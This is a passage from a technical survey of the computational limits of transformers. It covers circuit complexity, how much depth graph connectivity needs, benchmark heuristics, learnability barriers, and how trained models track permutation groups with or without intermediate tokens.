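The five-gate circuit isn't a formula, because gate 1 feeds both gate 2 and gate 4. Writing it as a formula means writing "x AND y" twice. This copying can make a formula much larger than its circuit. Suppose each level of a circuit has two gates, and both take their inputs from the two gates below. Twenty levels contain only 40 gates, but the inputs appear 1,048,576 times in the formula for a gate at the top.

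Even a deeply nested formula can be evaluated in few parallel rounds. The method starts from a gate whose subformula contains about one third to two thirds of all the gates. One processor evaluates that subformula while others evaluate the rest twice, once assuming the gate's value is 0 and once assuming it is 1. They then keep the result that matches the actual value. Each part can be split again the same way, so a formula with 1,000 gates takes about 17 rounds. In a circuit, one part may feed the rest through many wires, and k wires would require up to 2^k evaluations of the rest.

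Formula evaluation and the cup puzzle are both complete for NC1, so each reduces to the other. A benchmark of nested logical expressions therefore has the same level of difficulty as the cup puzzle, however deep the nesting.

### Why random circuits may be easy

P-completeness concerns the hardest circuits, while Li, Liu and colleagues generate theirs at random. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues use two sets of Sudoku puzzles to illustrate how problems that take the same total work can differ. A solver can fill in many squares independently in the easy set, but each square depends on others in the hard set. Circuits with the same number of gates can likewise differ in how many gates can be evaluated independently, and the method of generating the circuits determines which kind is common.

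Suppose every gate takes its inputs from two earlier gates chosen at random. Tracing the connections back from the last gate soon leads to the beginning of the list, because each step jumps to a random earlier position. For m gates, the length of even the longest path almost always grows only in proportion to log m. A machine can evaluate such a circuit by exploring one path at a time and storing a few bits for each level. This takes only logarithmic memory, so evaluating these circuits is no harder than solving problems in L.

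Most of the gates also have no connection to the output. When circuits are generated this way, the last gate depends on about 2√m gates on average, or roughly 65 out of 1,000. Some of these don't affect the output either, because an AND gate with one input equal to 0 outputs 0 whatever its other input is.

Guessing can also score above 50%. If the two inputs to the last gate are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, an AND gate outputs 0 with probability 3/4, and an OR gate outputs 1 with probability 3/4. A model that reads only the type of the last gate could then score 75% on circuits that end in AND or OR.

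A more demanding generator would arrange the gates in many wide layers and connect each gate only to the layer below. It would also have to balance the answers and check that changing a single input bit often changes the output. Even then, P-completeness wouldn't guarantee that these random circuits were hard. Random lists of permutations from A5 are guaranteed to be hard if TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured, and a generator could write each list as a circuit that composes the permutations one after another. But those circuits would be no harder than the cup puzzle.

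## How much depth does graph connectivity need?

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges, each linking two vertices. In the connectivity task, the input describes a graph and names two vertices, s and t, and the model must decide whether a path of edges leads from s to t. Many reasoning problems have this form. For example, if a implies b and b implies c, a path of implications leads from a to c.

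Experimenters encode graphs in several ways. A list of edges takes two tokens per edge, so "1 2 2 3 4 5" describes edges between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5. An adjacency matrix has an entry for every pair of vertices, which is 1 if an edge links them and 0 otherwise. A graph with 1,000 vertices and 2,000 edges takes 4,000 tokens as a list, but a million as a matrix with one token per entry. Some experiments instead give the model one vector per vertex, containing that vertex's row of the matrix. This saves the model some work, because each position starts with a list of one vertex's neighbours.

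### Undirected and directed graphs

A path in an undirected graph can cross an edge either way, while a path in a directed graph must follow each edge's direction. As with products of Boolean matrices, a machine with logarithmic memory has to guess which edge to take at each fork in a directed graph, and directed reachability is complete for NL. Omer Reingold showed in a 2008 paper that such a machine can solve the undirected problem without guessing, which makes that problem complete for L. Directed reachability is just as hard in the worst case when cycles are forbidden, but it becomes easier when each vertex has only one outgoing edge, because the machine then has no choice to guess.

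Proving that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve connectivity requires a weaker assumption for directed graphs (TC0 ≠ NL) than for undirected graphs (TC0 ≠ L).

### Path doubling

The standard parallel method doubles the maximum path length it can detect in each round. If a path of at most four steps leads from i to k, and another leads from k to j, then j is at most eight steps from i. The table shows this for nine vertices in a row, numbered 1 to 9.

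| Round | Longest distance covered | Pairs known to be connected | Example of a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 8 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 1 and 3, through 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 26 | 1 and 5, through 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 1 and 9, through 5 |

After three rounds, the method has found all 36 pairs. In a graph with n vertices, no shortest path has more than n − 1 steps, so log₂ n rounds, rounded up, are always enough. The method also works for directed graphs. It shortens the search by doing more work in parallel. Each round tries every possible middle vertex for every pair, which makes n³ combinations, or 729 for nine vertices.

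Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, carry out path doubling with a transformer that repeats a block of two layers:

1. The input consists of n² tokens for the adjacency matrix, n³ blank padding tokens, and the two vertices in question. The padding tokens contain no information, but they provide one position for every triple (i, k, j).
2. Seventeen initial layers work out which pair or triple each position stands for. They also mark every pair (i, j) in which i equals j or an edge leads from i to j.
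3. In the first repeated layer, position (i, k, j) looks up the pairs (i, k) and (k, j) and stores a 1 if both are marked.
4. In the second repeated layer, position (i, j) spreads its attention evenly over its n triples. If any of them stores a 1, it marks the pair.
5. After log₂ n repetitions, rounded up, a last layer looks up the pair (s, t).

The total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with d layers can therefore handle any graph of up to 2^((d − 20)/2) vertices. This simplified bound allows for rounding, and the exact formula sometimes allows larger graphs. With 32 layers, the bound gives 64 vertices and the exact formula gives 128. With 80 layers, the exact formula gives about 2.1 billion.

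With 80 layers, depth puts practically no limit on the size of the graph, as Merrill and Sabharwal say, but padding does. A graph with 128 vertices needs about 2.1 million padding tokens, and one with 2.1 billion vertices would need about 10^28. An input of a million tokens has room for at most 99 vertices. Because the pairs come before the triples in the input, the construction also requires some attention heads that can read later positions, which an ordinary language model doesn't have.

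Extra width or padding can't replace the extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model of fixed depth stays inside TC0 even if its width or number of padding tokens grows polynomially with the input.

### Layers as rounds of communication

The conjecture that TC0 and L differ implies that depth must grow with the size of the graph, but doesn't determine how fast. It doesn't rule out a construction whose depth grows like log log n. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) obtains a rate by comparing transformers with *massively parallel computation*, a model of large data centres in which many machines split an input too big for any one of them. In each round, every machine does any computation on its own memory, then exchanges messages that must fit into that memory.

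Transformers and these protocols can simulate each other. If the machines' memories are small enough, a transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate a protocol with R rounds, using attention to deliver the messages. Conversely, a protocol can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's depth. A known protocol for undirected graphs therefore yields a transformer that finds all connected components, which are groups of vertices joined by paths. Its depth is proportional to log D, where the *diameter* D is the largest distance between two vertices in the same component. The number of vertices matters much less, so a shallow transformer can be enough for a graph with a million vertices if they are all within a few steps of one another.

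The matching lower bound depends on the *one-versus-two-cycle conjecture*, which concerns distinguishing a single cycle of N vertices from two cycles of N/2 vertices each. Every vertex has two neighbours in both graphs, so they look the same from any small neighbourhood. According to the conjecture, if each machine's memory is smaller than N to some power below 1, a protocol needs a number of rounds at least proportional to log N to tell them apart. If the conjecture holds, a transformer that decides connectivity for graphs of diameter up to D needs depth at least proportional to log D.

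This conclusion applies only to fairly narrow models and large diameters. The number of heads times the vector dimension must grow no faster than D^(1 − ε) for some fixed ε above 0, and D must be at least N^ε. Width must be limited because Sanford and colleagues let the feed-forward networks compute any function, so a model whose vectors could hold the whole graph could solve the task in one layer.

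*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, by Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), extends the lower bound to models with polynomially many padding tokens. Under the conjecture, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible depth. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues show that logarithmic depth is also enough for directed reachability and shortest paths, but their construction needs vectors whose dimension grows slightly faster than the square root of the input length. For undirected connectivity, the dimension can grow as any small positive power of the input length.

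### What trained models learn

In their work on massively parallel computation, Sanford and colleagues also tested whether transformers learn path doubling in training. Their task repeats a lookup k times. For example, the string "baebcabebdea" ends in a. The previous a is followed by b, and the last b before that one is followed by c, so two lookups give c. Each position points to at most one earlier position, so the model has to follow k edges in a directed graph. On strings of 100 letters, four-layer transformers handled up to 4 lookups, five-layer ones 8, and six-layer ones 16. The attention patterns in the trained models closely matched the results of intermediate lookups, as expected if the models use path doubling.

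Training on general undirected graphs is less reliable. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified transformer that receives one row of the adjacency matrix per vertex. They prove that L layers can solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L. Each layer triples the reach because attention combines three lists of neighbours. Two layers are therefore enough for the nine-vertex path. Vertices 1 and 3 are both neighbours of 2, so attention in the first layer adds vertex 3's list to vertex 1's, which now extends to vertex 4. In the second layer, the lists of vertices 1 and 7 both contain 4, so vertex 1's list grows to include 9.

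The limit is exact if the model's attention weights can't be negative, because every such model with L layers fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. Trained models matched this limit even when their weights could be negative. Two-layer models were over 99% accurate for vertices up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer models for vertices up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit as the simplified one.

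Ye and colleagues then trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. On new graphs of the same kind, the models almost always got every pair of vertices right. They almost always failed on a graph made of two separate chains of ten vertices, and on one made of two cliques (groups in which every vertex has an edge to every other). Two layers were deep enough for the chains, since no two vertices in a chain of ten are more than 9 steps apart.

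The simplified model helps explain the failure. Its weights divide into one part that follows edges and another that uses only each vertex's *degree*, the number of its neighbours. The second part predicts a connection when both vertices have high degrees. This often works on random graphs, but it fails on the two cliques, where every vertex has nine neighbours.

The training data determine whether the edge-following part of the model or the degree shortcut dominates. When two connected vertices are farther apart than the model's layers can reach, the edge-following part can't connect them, and only the shortcut reduces the error. On disconnected pairs, the shortcut increases the error because it wrongly predicts that they are connected. If nearly all the training graphs are within the model's reach, the shortcut disappears.

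Ye and colleagues therefore removed all graphs with a diameter above 9 and retrained the two-layer transformer. It then solved the two chains and did better on the cliques. In the simplified model, a small share of graphs with diameters too large for it to handle did no harm.

Training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer model, which can reach 3 steps, generalised best when the training graphs had diameters of up to 3. With a limit of 2, it failed on longer test chains, and with a limit of 4, it struggled on short ones as well. Adding layers to the standard transformer didn't help on the unrestricted random graphs, perhaps because random graphs with 20 vertices have too few long paths for a deeper model to learn to use all its layers. Distances beyond the model's reach can't explain those failures, because three layers should cover 27 steps, more than any shortest path in a 20-vertex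 graph.

### High scores without finding paths

Random graphs make connectivity look easier than it is, partly because their paths are short. In a large random graph with n vertices and an average of three neighbours per vertex, distances grow only like log n. With 1,000 vertices, typical distances are about six steps, which path doubling covers in three rounds.

A model can also score well by exploiting component sizes. About 94% of the vertices in such a graph belong to one giant component, so always answering "connected" is right for about 88% of randomly chosen pairs. Most of the remaining vertices have no edges at all. A model that answers "connected" unless one of the two vertices has no neighbours would be right about 98% of the time without following any paths.

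These effects make the results on GraphQA, a public collection of graph problems, hard to interpret. Its connectivity task uses small undirected graphs. Sanford and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 60 million parameters on GraphQA, without intermediate tokens. Accuracy on connectivity was 92.9% after 1,000 training examples and 98.0% after 100,000. On shortest paths, it rose from 57.4% to about 97%.

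The test graphs have only 5 to 20 vertices and average about 12 vertices and 40 edges. Since 12 vertices allow 66 edges, more than half of all pairs in a graph of this size are direct neighbours. One of the other networks in the comparison scored 83.8% on connectivity with both the small and the large training set, probably because it always answered "connected". According to the paper, these graphs don't resemble the worst cases in the theory. In GraphQA's cycle detection task, the shortest cycle has more than three vertices in only 3.2% of cases.

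Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* that balancing the answers doesn't remove every shortcut. They used directed random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges. In half of the questions, the two vertices were 1 to 4 steps apart, and in the other half they were in separate components. A transformer reached about 80% accuracy, recognising every connected pair but only about 60% of the disconnected ones.

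A simple rule does slightly better. It answers "not connected" if the starting vertex has no outgoing edge or the target has no incoming edge, and "connected" otherwise. In these graphs, more than a third of vertices have no outgoing edge, and equally many have no incoming edge, so the rule catches over 60% of the disconnected pairs. It is never wrong about a connected pair, and its overall accuracy is about 82%. In almost every case where the transformer answered "not connected", the pair met one of the rule's two conditions. Abbe and colleagues then tested the transformer on graphs made only of cycles, in which every vertex has one incoming and one outgoing edge. It always answered "connected" and scored 50%, even when the vertices were only two steps apart.

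A better benchmark has to control distance directly. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) uses directed graphs without cycles and grades each problem by its *lookahead*, the number of steps the model must search from the start to find the goal. The simplest generator puts the vertices in a line and draws random edges from left to right. It allows at most four edges into each vertex because dense graphs usually have a very small lookahead. The paper also designs its training data so that simple heuristics don't help. Ye and colleagues cite it for finding that transformers have more difficulty learning the task as the graphs grow.

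### The globality barrier

Abbe and colleagues designed the *cycle task* to remove the shortcuts. The graph is either one directed cycle of 2n vertices, with the two queried vertices n steps apart, or two cycles of n vertices, with one queried vertex in each. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture concerns the same two shapes. All vertices have the same degree, and the two answers are equally common.

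GPT-2-style transformers with about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters were trained on this task, using 512 new examples at every iteration. Training time rose roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model did not learn the task within 100,000 iterations when n was 7 or more, although path doubling covers seven steps in three rounds.

To explain this, Abbe and colleagues define the *globality degree* of a task as the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with the count of each token in the input, give some information about the answer. This information can be slight, but it can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. In the cycle task, any n − 1 edges look the same whether the graph has one cycle or two, so the globality degree is at least n. They conjecture that a transformer with random initial weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if the globality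 degree stays constant as the input grows, and that this is also sufficient under some conditions on the data.

They prove the negative half for a variant of the cycle task. The vertices form n groups of three, arranged in a ring, and each group's edges lead to the next group. The graph is either one cycle of 3n vertices or three cycles of n. Rearranging the input in certain ways produces many other tasks whose answers are almost uncorrelated. Random initial weights are not biased towards any of these tasks, so the gradient contains almost no information about which one the model is being trained on, much as in k-parity. The proof covers models of polynomial size, with attention in both directions, random position codes and a polynomial amount of training.

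Each step around the ring permutes three objects, so this variant is equivalent to the three-cup puzzle, which can be solved in constant depth by counting. The barrier therefore prevents successful training even on a task that doesn't need more depth for larger inputs.

The globality degree doesn't account for everything that makes a task hard to learn. Full parity has a globality degree of 0 because the number of ones in a string determines its parity. Abbe and colleagues expect that some transformers can learn full parity, but the globality degree doesn't reflect the steep minima that make parity hard to learn on long strings.

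The barrier also depends on the training examples. When Abbe and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of cycle tasks with n from 2 to 7, it learned the smaller sizes first and began to improve on n = 7 within the first 30,000 iterations. The easier examples lower the globality degree of the mixture. The lookup models that learned path doubling had a similar advantage, because their training mixed all values of k from 0 to 16.

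Intermediate tokens help more, but only with the right supervision. Abbe and colleagues extend their impossibility proof to models that can write polynomially many intermediate tokens but receive no training signal about what to write. But a model trained to write the path from the starting vertex, one vertex at a time, learned the cycle task easily even as n grew. To write the next vertex, it only needs to find the edge that leaves the current one, so the globality degree falls to 3.

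That model still failed on paths longer than those in training. With 40 vertices in every graph, it learned to follow 10 steps perfectly but couldn't follow 20. Abbe and colleagues solved this with an *inductive scratchpad*, which hides every intermediate token except the latest vertex and renumbers the positions so that each step looks the same. The model then only had to learn a single step, and it solved the 20-step problems too.

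## What do transformers learn when they must answer at once?

A 12-layer model that solves the cup puzzle for 100 swaps in a single forward pass must use a faster method than applying the swaps one by one. Several research teams have trained transformers on such word problems without intermediate tokens, and some have studied the internals of the trained models to find out how they work.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied *automata*, machines that have a fixed number of states and update their state with each input they read. The automaton for parity has two states, and the one for the cup puzzle has 120. Given a list of T inputs, the model must output the state after each one. A solution is a *shortcut* if its depth grows more slowly than T.

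The width of an interesting shortcut should grow only polynomially with the length of the list. Without this limit, a model could cut the list into blocks and look up each block's effect in a table. For a list of 10,000 bits, 100 layers could handle 100 bits each, but each table would need 2^100 entries.

### Shortcuts of logarithmic and constant depth

Every automaton has a shortcut of depth log₂ T, rounded up. The shortcut combines inputs in a tree, as in the cup puzzle, and stores the effect of each stretch of inputs as a map from each possible starting state to the resulting state. Position 8 covers inputs 7 and 8 after one layer, inputs 5 to 8 after two, and all eight after three.

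The model processes all positions in parallel, so seven layers give the state after each of 100 inputs. To track one cup among five, it needs vectors of only 12 numbers, with five for each of the two maps it combines and two for the position.

*Solvable* automata, which contain no non-solvable group such as A5, also have shortcuts of constant depth. The construction uses a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes that breaks any automaton down into simple parts that feed into one another. For a solvable automaton, the parts are modular counters and memory cells that some inputs overwrite. One layer can simulate each part, and the number of parts depends on the automaton, not on T. The feed-forward networks must widen in proportion to T, because they must store the remainder for every possible count.

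The memory cells are needed for steps that can't be undone. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a row of nine squares and stays put if a move would take it past an end. With a small change to the architecture, two layers can track it. The first adds up the moves, and the second finds the last time the marker was at an end and counts only the moves since then. Liu, Ash and colleagues found similar patterns in a trained four-layer model, where first-layer attention was spread evenly over the list and last-layer heads picked out the most recent visits to each end.

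### Accuracy at each depth

To see which shortcuts models learn, the researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using lists of 100 random inputs. Training used *dense supervision*, in which the model must output the correct state at every position but can't read its earlier answers. The table shows the percentage of positions that models got right for six groups. Each figure is the best of 20 runs, except in the last column.

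| Group | Elements | Solvable? | 3 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | Median run, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | Yes | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 100 | 86.4 |
| S3 | 6 | Yes | 47.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.2 |
| A4 | 12 | Yes | 49.1 | 82.3 | 98.0 | 100 | 82.6 |
| S4 | 24 | Yes | 22.0 | 44.8 | 72.5 | 98.7 | 88.1 |
| A5 | 60 | No | 32.5 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S5 | 120 | No | 14.6 | 28.4 | 51.8 | 97.2 | 91.3 |

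The best models passed 99% accuracy on every automaton at some depth. S5 needed the most layers, which fits the theory. But solvability doesn't explain the rest of the table. S4, which is solvable, was almost as hard as S5, and A4, also solvable, needed more layers than A5, even though A5 is non-solvable and contains A4.

Liu, Ash and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison between A4 and A5, because the labels for A5, the larger group, carry more information. The input lists also differed, using two different permutations for A4, three for A5, and eight for S4 and S5.

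The experiment also can't distinguish between the two kinds of shortcut, and the paper doesn't claim that it can. The logarithmic method needs only seven layers for 100 inputs, so a 12-layer model can handle them without a constant-depth shortcut.

Training was unstable. Half of the 12-layer parity runs scored 86.4% or less, and in some runs accuracy rose and then fell. Training also depended on the dense labels. When Liu, Ash and colleagues hid the labels at random positions, accuracy on S5 fell as labels became rarer, but accuracy on parity stayed high. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, stayed accurate on both tasks.

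### Unfamiliar counts and longer lists

Models could score highly on random lists without having learned the general rule. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers on parity using 40-bit strings in which zeros and ones were equally likely, then tested them on strings of the same length with 5% to 95% ones. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the share of ones moved away from half, while the LSTM made no mistakes.

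The transformers may count the ones and then recall whether that count is odd, which works only for counts they have seen often enough. In training, a 40-bit string with 36 or more ones turns up about once in ten million strings, but 36 is the average when 90% of the bits are ones. Accuracy dropped as the number of ones moved away from 20, which supports this explanation.

Low counts caused more errors than high ones, though the two are equally rare in full strings. With dense supervision, low counts are common in training but occur mostly near the start of a string, and the model may learn to associate them with early positions. Adding a random offset to the position numbers in training made the models much better at low counts.

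The transformers also failed on strings longer than 40 bits. Random offsets helped here too, but didn't restore perfect accuracy. In machine learning, "shortcut" usually means a superficial cue that works only on familiar data. A counting circuit that a model has only partly learned fails in much the same way, though an exact one isn't a shortcut in this sense.

### Three groups with 60 elements

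*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) makes a more controlled comparison, using the 60-element groups Z60 (commutative), A4 × Z5 (solvable but not commutative) and A5 (not solvable). Each element has its own token, so the tasks differ only in their multiplication tables.

Training again used dense supervision and included all 3,600 two-element lists, which together cover the whole multiplication table. For each list length, Merrill and colleagues looked for the fewest layers a model needed to get more than 90% of the test lists entirely right. This test is stricter than accuracy per position. A model that is right 99% of the time at each of 20 positions, with independent errors, gets only 82% of the lists entirely right.

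If TC0 and NC1 differ, the required depth must eventually grow with length for A5, but not for the other two groups. The transformers did need more layers for longer lists from A5. Unexpectedly, they also needed more for longer lists from A4 × Z5, which is solvable, though at any given depth they did at least as well on it as on A5.

A single-layer recurrent network learned all three groups at every length tested, so the tasks could be learned from these examples.

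The experiment also included *state-space models*, which pass a state from token to token like a recurrent network but update it by a linear rule. Each new state is a matrix times the old state, plus a contribution from the new token. The state after n tokens therefore depends on products of these matrices, which a computer can calculate in parallel.

How hard those products are to compute depends on the matrices. The model S4 (unrelated to the group S4) uses the same matrix at every token, so it only needs powers of one matrix. In Mamba, the matrix changes with the token but is diagonal, so multiplying the matrices only requires multiplying their diagonal entries. Threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product in constant depth, and Merrill and colleagues prove that both models stay inside TC0 at log precision. In the experiment, both models needed more layers for longer lists from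 the two non-commutative groups, but never more than the transformer did.

A modified version of the S4 model lets each token select its own full matrix. Since a matrix can represent any permutation, one layer can compose any number of them. This version learned all three groups with a single layer, as the recurrent network did. A model that carries a state from token to token can therefore track permutations only if its update rule can represent them.

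### Combining neighbours, or finding the sign first

The number of layers a model needs doesn't reveal which method it uses. Li, Guo and Andreas examined this directly in models trained on S3 and S5, mostly Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers. They generated a million lists of 100 permutations for each group, trained on 90% of them with dense supervision, and compared the trained models with four possible methods:

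1. *Step by step.* Each layer applies one more permutation.
2. *Constant depth.* A fixed number of layers finds the answer by counting, as is possible for S3.
3. *Tree.* Each layer combines neighbouring stretches, as in the logarithmic shortcut.
4. *Sign first.* The early layers count the odd permutations to find the sign of the product. A tree then supplies the rest of the answer.

Some of the evidence came from *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to read a given fact, such as the current state, from a model's internal vectors. A model that worked step by step would make the state readable at one more position per layer, while one that used a tree should double the number of readable positions with each layer. In the trained models, the accuracy of the state probes rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected with a tree.

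Probes show only that information is present, so Li, Guo and Andreas also used *activation patching* to test whether the model uses it. They ran a model on a list of permutations, changed the first one, and ran the model again. During the second run, they replaced some internal vectors with those from the first run and checked whether this restored the original answer.

With eight permutations, a tree moves information about the first one from position 1 in the input to position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two, and position 8 after three. Restoring the vectors at positions 1 to 3 after the second layer should therefore change nothing, while restoring positions 1 to 4 should bring back the original answer. Some of the trained models showed this pattern.

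Other models matched the sign-first method. When the changed permutation had the same sign as the original, patching gave the tree pattern. When the sign differed, restoring only part of the list after the early layers left the model with an answer of the wrong sign. Probes on S3 also fit this method. On lists whose full state wasn't yet readable, they gave the correct state a probability of about one third from about the second layer on. This is the probability expected from knowing only the sign, since three of the six permutations have each sign.

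The two types of model differed in other ways. Each attention score in the table is the share of list lengths at which a head put significantly more attention on odd permutations than on even ones.

| | Tree | Sign first |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear probe read the sign? | Only in the last layer, or not at all | Yes, from early layers on |
| Highest attention score, S3 | 3.3% | 90.1% |
| Highest attention score, S5 | 5.9% | 83.6% |
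| What the model learns first | Sign and state together | The sign at all lengths, then the state |
| What fails first on longer lists | Sign and state together | The state |

Models of both types were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the 100 permutations used in training, and then abruptly got worse. The tree models generally stayed accurate on longer lists than the sign-first models did, and reached a lower loss. When the training lists were lengthened in stages, tree models trained on 25 permutations could already handle 50, but sign-first models could not. The sign-first models seem to have learned the second part of their method in a brittle way, perhaps partly by memorising cases.

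Changing only the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned. Architecture and starting weights strongly influenced the outcome, but model size had little effect. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models tended to learn the tree method if they were pretrained on ordinary text, and the sign-first method if they started from random weights.

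Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which method a model learned. Models trained to predict only the sign before moving on to the full task learned the sign-first method. Models trained from scratch learned the tree method when they were first trained on artificial documents that used permutations as words, with certain words tending to occur together. Random documents had no effect, so these co-occurrence patterns seem to have caused the change.

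Each of these tests looks for patterns that a method should produce, but a different method could produce the same patterns. Li, Guo and Andreas therefore describe the models as consistent with the two methods, and expect the real mechanisms to be more complicated. In the tree models, for instance, the strongest attention links formed several overlapping trees with redundant connections. The results are stronger evidence against the alternatives. No model appeared to work step by step, and none appeared to use counting alone, even on S3.

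### What longer lists cost in depth and width

A tree should need a fixed number of extra layers each time the list doubles in length. Merrill and Sabharwal measured this number on A5, where the sign gives no information. They trained transformers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 permutations, varying the depth from 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512, and the width from 128 to 1,024 at a depth of 6 layers. For each size, they recorded the last position at which the best training run was at least 95% accurate.

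With d for the number of layers, w for the width and n for that last position, the results fit two formulas:

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (width 512)

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 (6 layers)

The fits explain 93% and 98% of the variation. Doubling the length of the list requires about five more layers, while doubling the width adds only about seven permutations. The table shows the lengths the formulas give for some of the models.

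| Layers, at width 512 | Longest list | Width, with 6 layers | Longest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 128 | 9 |
| 12 | 55 | 256 | 16 |
| 18 | 132 | 512 | 23 |
| 24 | 313 | 1,024 | 30 |

A model could go from 23 permutations to 55 by having 12 layers instead of 6. With 6 layers, it would need a width of about 11,000 according to the second formula. That width is far outside the tested range, and the formula is based on only four widths, but the difference between the two series is large and fits the theory that polynomial width can't replace extra layers if TC0 and NC1 differ.

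Merrill and Sabharwal also compare the measured 4.8 layers per doubling with their own two constructions. One repeats the same block of layers and needs eight layers per doubling. The other may use different weights for each length and needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, or four per doubling. They conclude that the trained models learned something comparably efficient.

However, the similar slope doesn't show that the method is the same. With 24 layers, the second construction handles lists of up to 16 permutations, about a twentieth of what the trained models managed. The construction by Liu, Ash and colleagues needs only one layer per doubling, so 24 layers could handle lists of more than 16 million, but it leaves out a standard component of transformers and relies on special position codes.

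The constants also depend on the task. By the first formula, a list of 100 permutations from A5 takes about 16 layers, but Liu, Ash and colleagues reached an accuracy that rounds to 100% with seven layers. Their lists contained only three different permutations, so four in a row could form only 81 sequences, compared with about 13 million when all 60 elements of A5 are used. A layer can probably combine several inputs at once when there are so few possible sequences, although the two studies also trained and scored their models differently.

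### Why a solvable group also needs more layers

The theory predicts the growth on A5 but not the growth on A4 × Z5. Merrill and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Transformers may be unable to solve the A4 × Z5 word problem at constant depth, even though TC0 circuits can, or a constant-depth solution may exist that training does not find.

The constant-depth construction for solvable automata favours the second explanation. It covers A4 × Z5 if the model's width can grow in proportion to list length, which is a modest requirement for short lists. The general bounds on the construction's size are very large for 60 states, but this group needs only two rounds of counting. A model with a few layers should therefore be able to express the solution at the lengths in the experiment.

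Training can find a single round of counting, as it did in the two-layer models that learned parity on 100 bits. A second round is probably harder to learn because it depends on the first. In S3, a model must know how many swaps come before each rotation to decide in which direction to count it, so the second count is of little use while the first is unreliable. On S3, the sign-first models found the sign by counting but used a tree for the rotations, which a second count could have handled.

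A tree works equally well for every group, solvable or not. If training usually leads to trees on non-commutative groups, the required depth will grow with length for all of them, whether or not TC0 and NC1 differ. The growth measured on A5 is therefore compatible with the conjecture that they differ, but provides little evidence for it. Better training could remove the need for more layers as length grows on A4 × Z5, but if the conjecture holds, on A5 it could at best reduce the number of layers added each time the length doubles.

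## What changes when the same models write out intermediate steps?

If a model can write down the current state after each permutation in a list, each forward pass only has to apply one more permutation. Li, Liu and colleagues extended this idea to circuits, proving that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a circuit with T gates computes if it writes roughly T intermediate tokens.

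### One token per gate

The proof puts the input bits and gates into one numbered list, with each gate after the gates that feed it. The model writes each gate's value, 0 or 1, as a token. Its position codes specify the circuit it evaluates. The code at each position contains the position's number, the type of the next gate, and the numbers of that gate's two inputs. It describes the next gate because a transformer's output at one position becomes the token at the following position.

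Li, Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit with two inputs and two gates. Gate 3 computes NOT of input 1, and gate 4 computes AND of input 2 and gate 3. If input 1 is 0 and input 2 is 1, the model proceeds as follows.

| Position | Token at this position | Next gate in the position code | Values that attention fetches | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (input) | None, the next token is an input | | |
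| 2 | 1 (input) | NOT of 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 (gate 3) | AND of 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 (gate 4) |

The last token is the answer. In each pass, attention fetches the values of a gate's inputs, and the feed-forward network applies the gate to them.

In a single pass, the model would have to compute gate 4 in a higher layer than gate 3, because gate 4 takes gate 3's value as an input. Once the model has written that value as a token, the next pass receives it at the bottom layer, just like an input bit. The thousandth gate in a chain therefore needs the same few layers as the second.

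The vectors need only about log n entries, enough to give every position a different code, with a fixed number of bits per entry. With a polynomial number of tokens, these models solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-size circuits, including every problem in P. This gain over a single pass is proven at constant precision, but at log precision it depends on the conjecture that some problems with polynomial-size circuits lie outside TC0. The cup puzzle can be solved with a number of tokens proportional to n, because the state is one of only 120 possibilities and a circuit can update it at each step with a fixed number of gates.

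A token can also compute more than a single gate. If precision can grow like log n and vector size polynomially with n, T tokens are equivalent to a circuit of about T gates, each of which can be an entire TC0 computation.

The construction stores the circuit in the model's position codes and uses a different model for each input length. It proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. It also relies on the content of the intermediate tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues use this reliance to explain a 2022 experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues, in which a language model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly.

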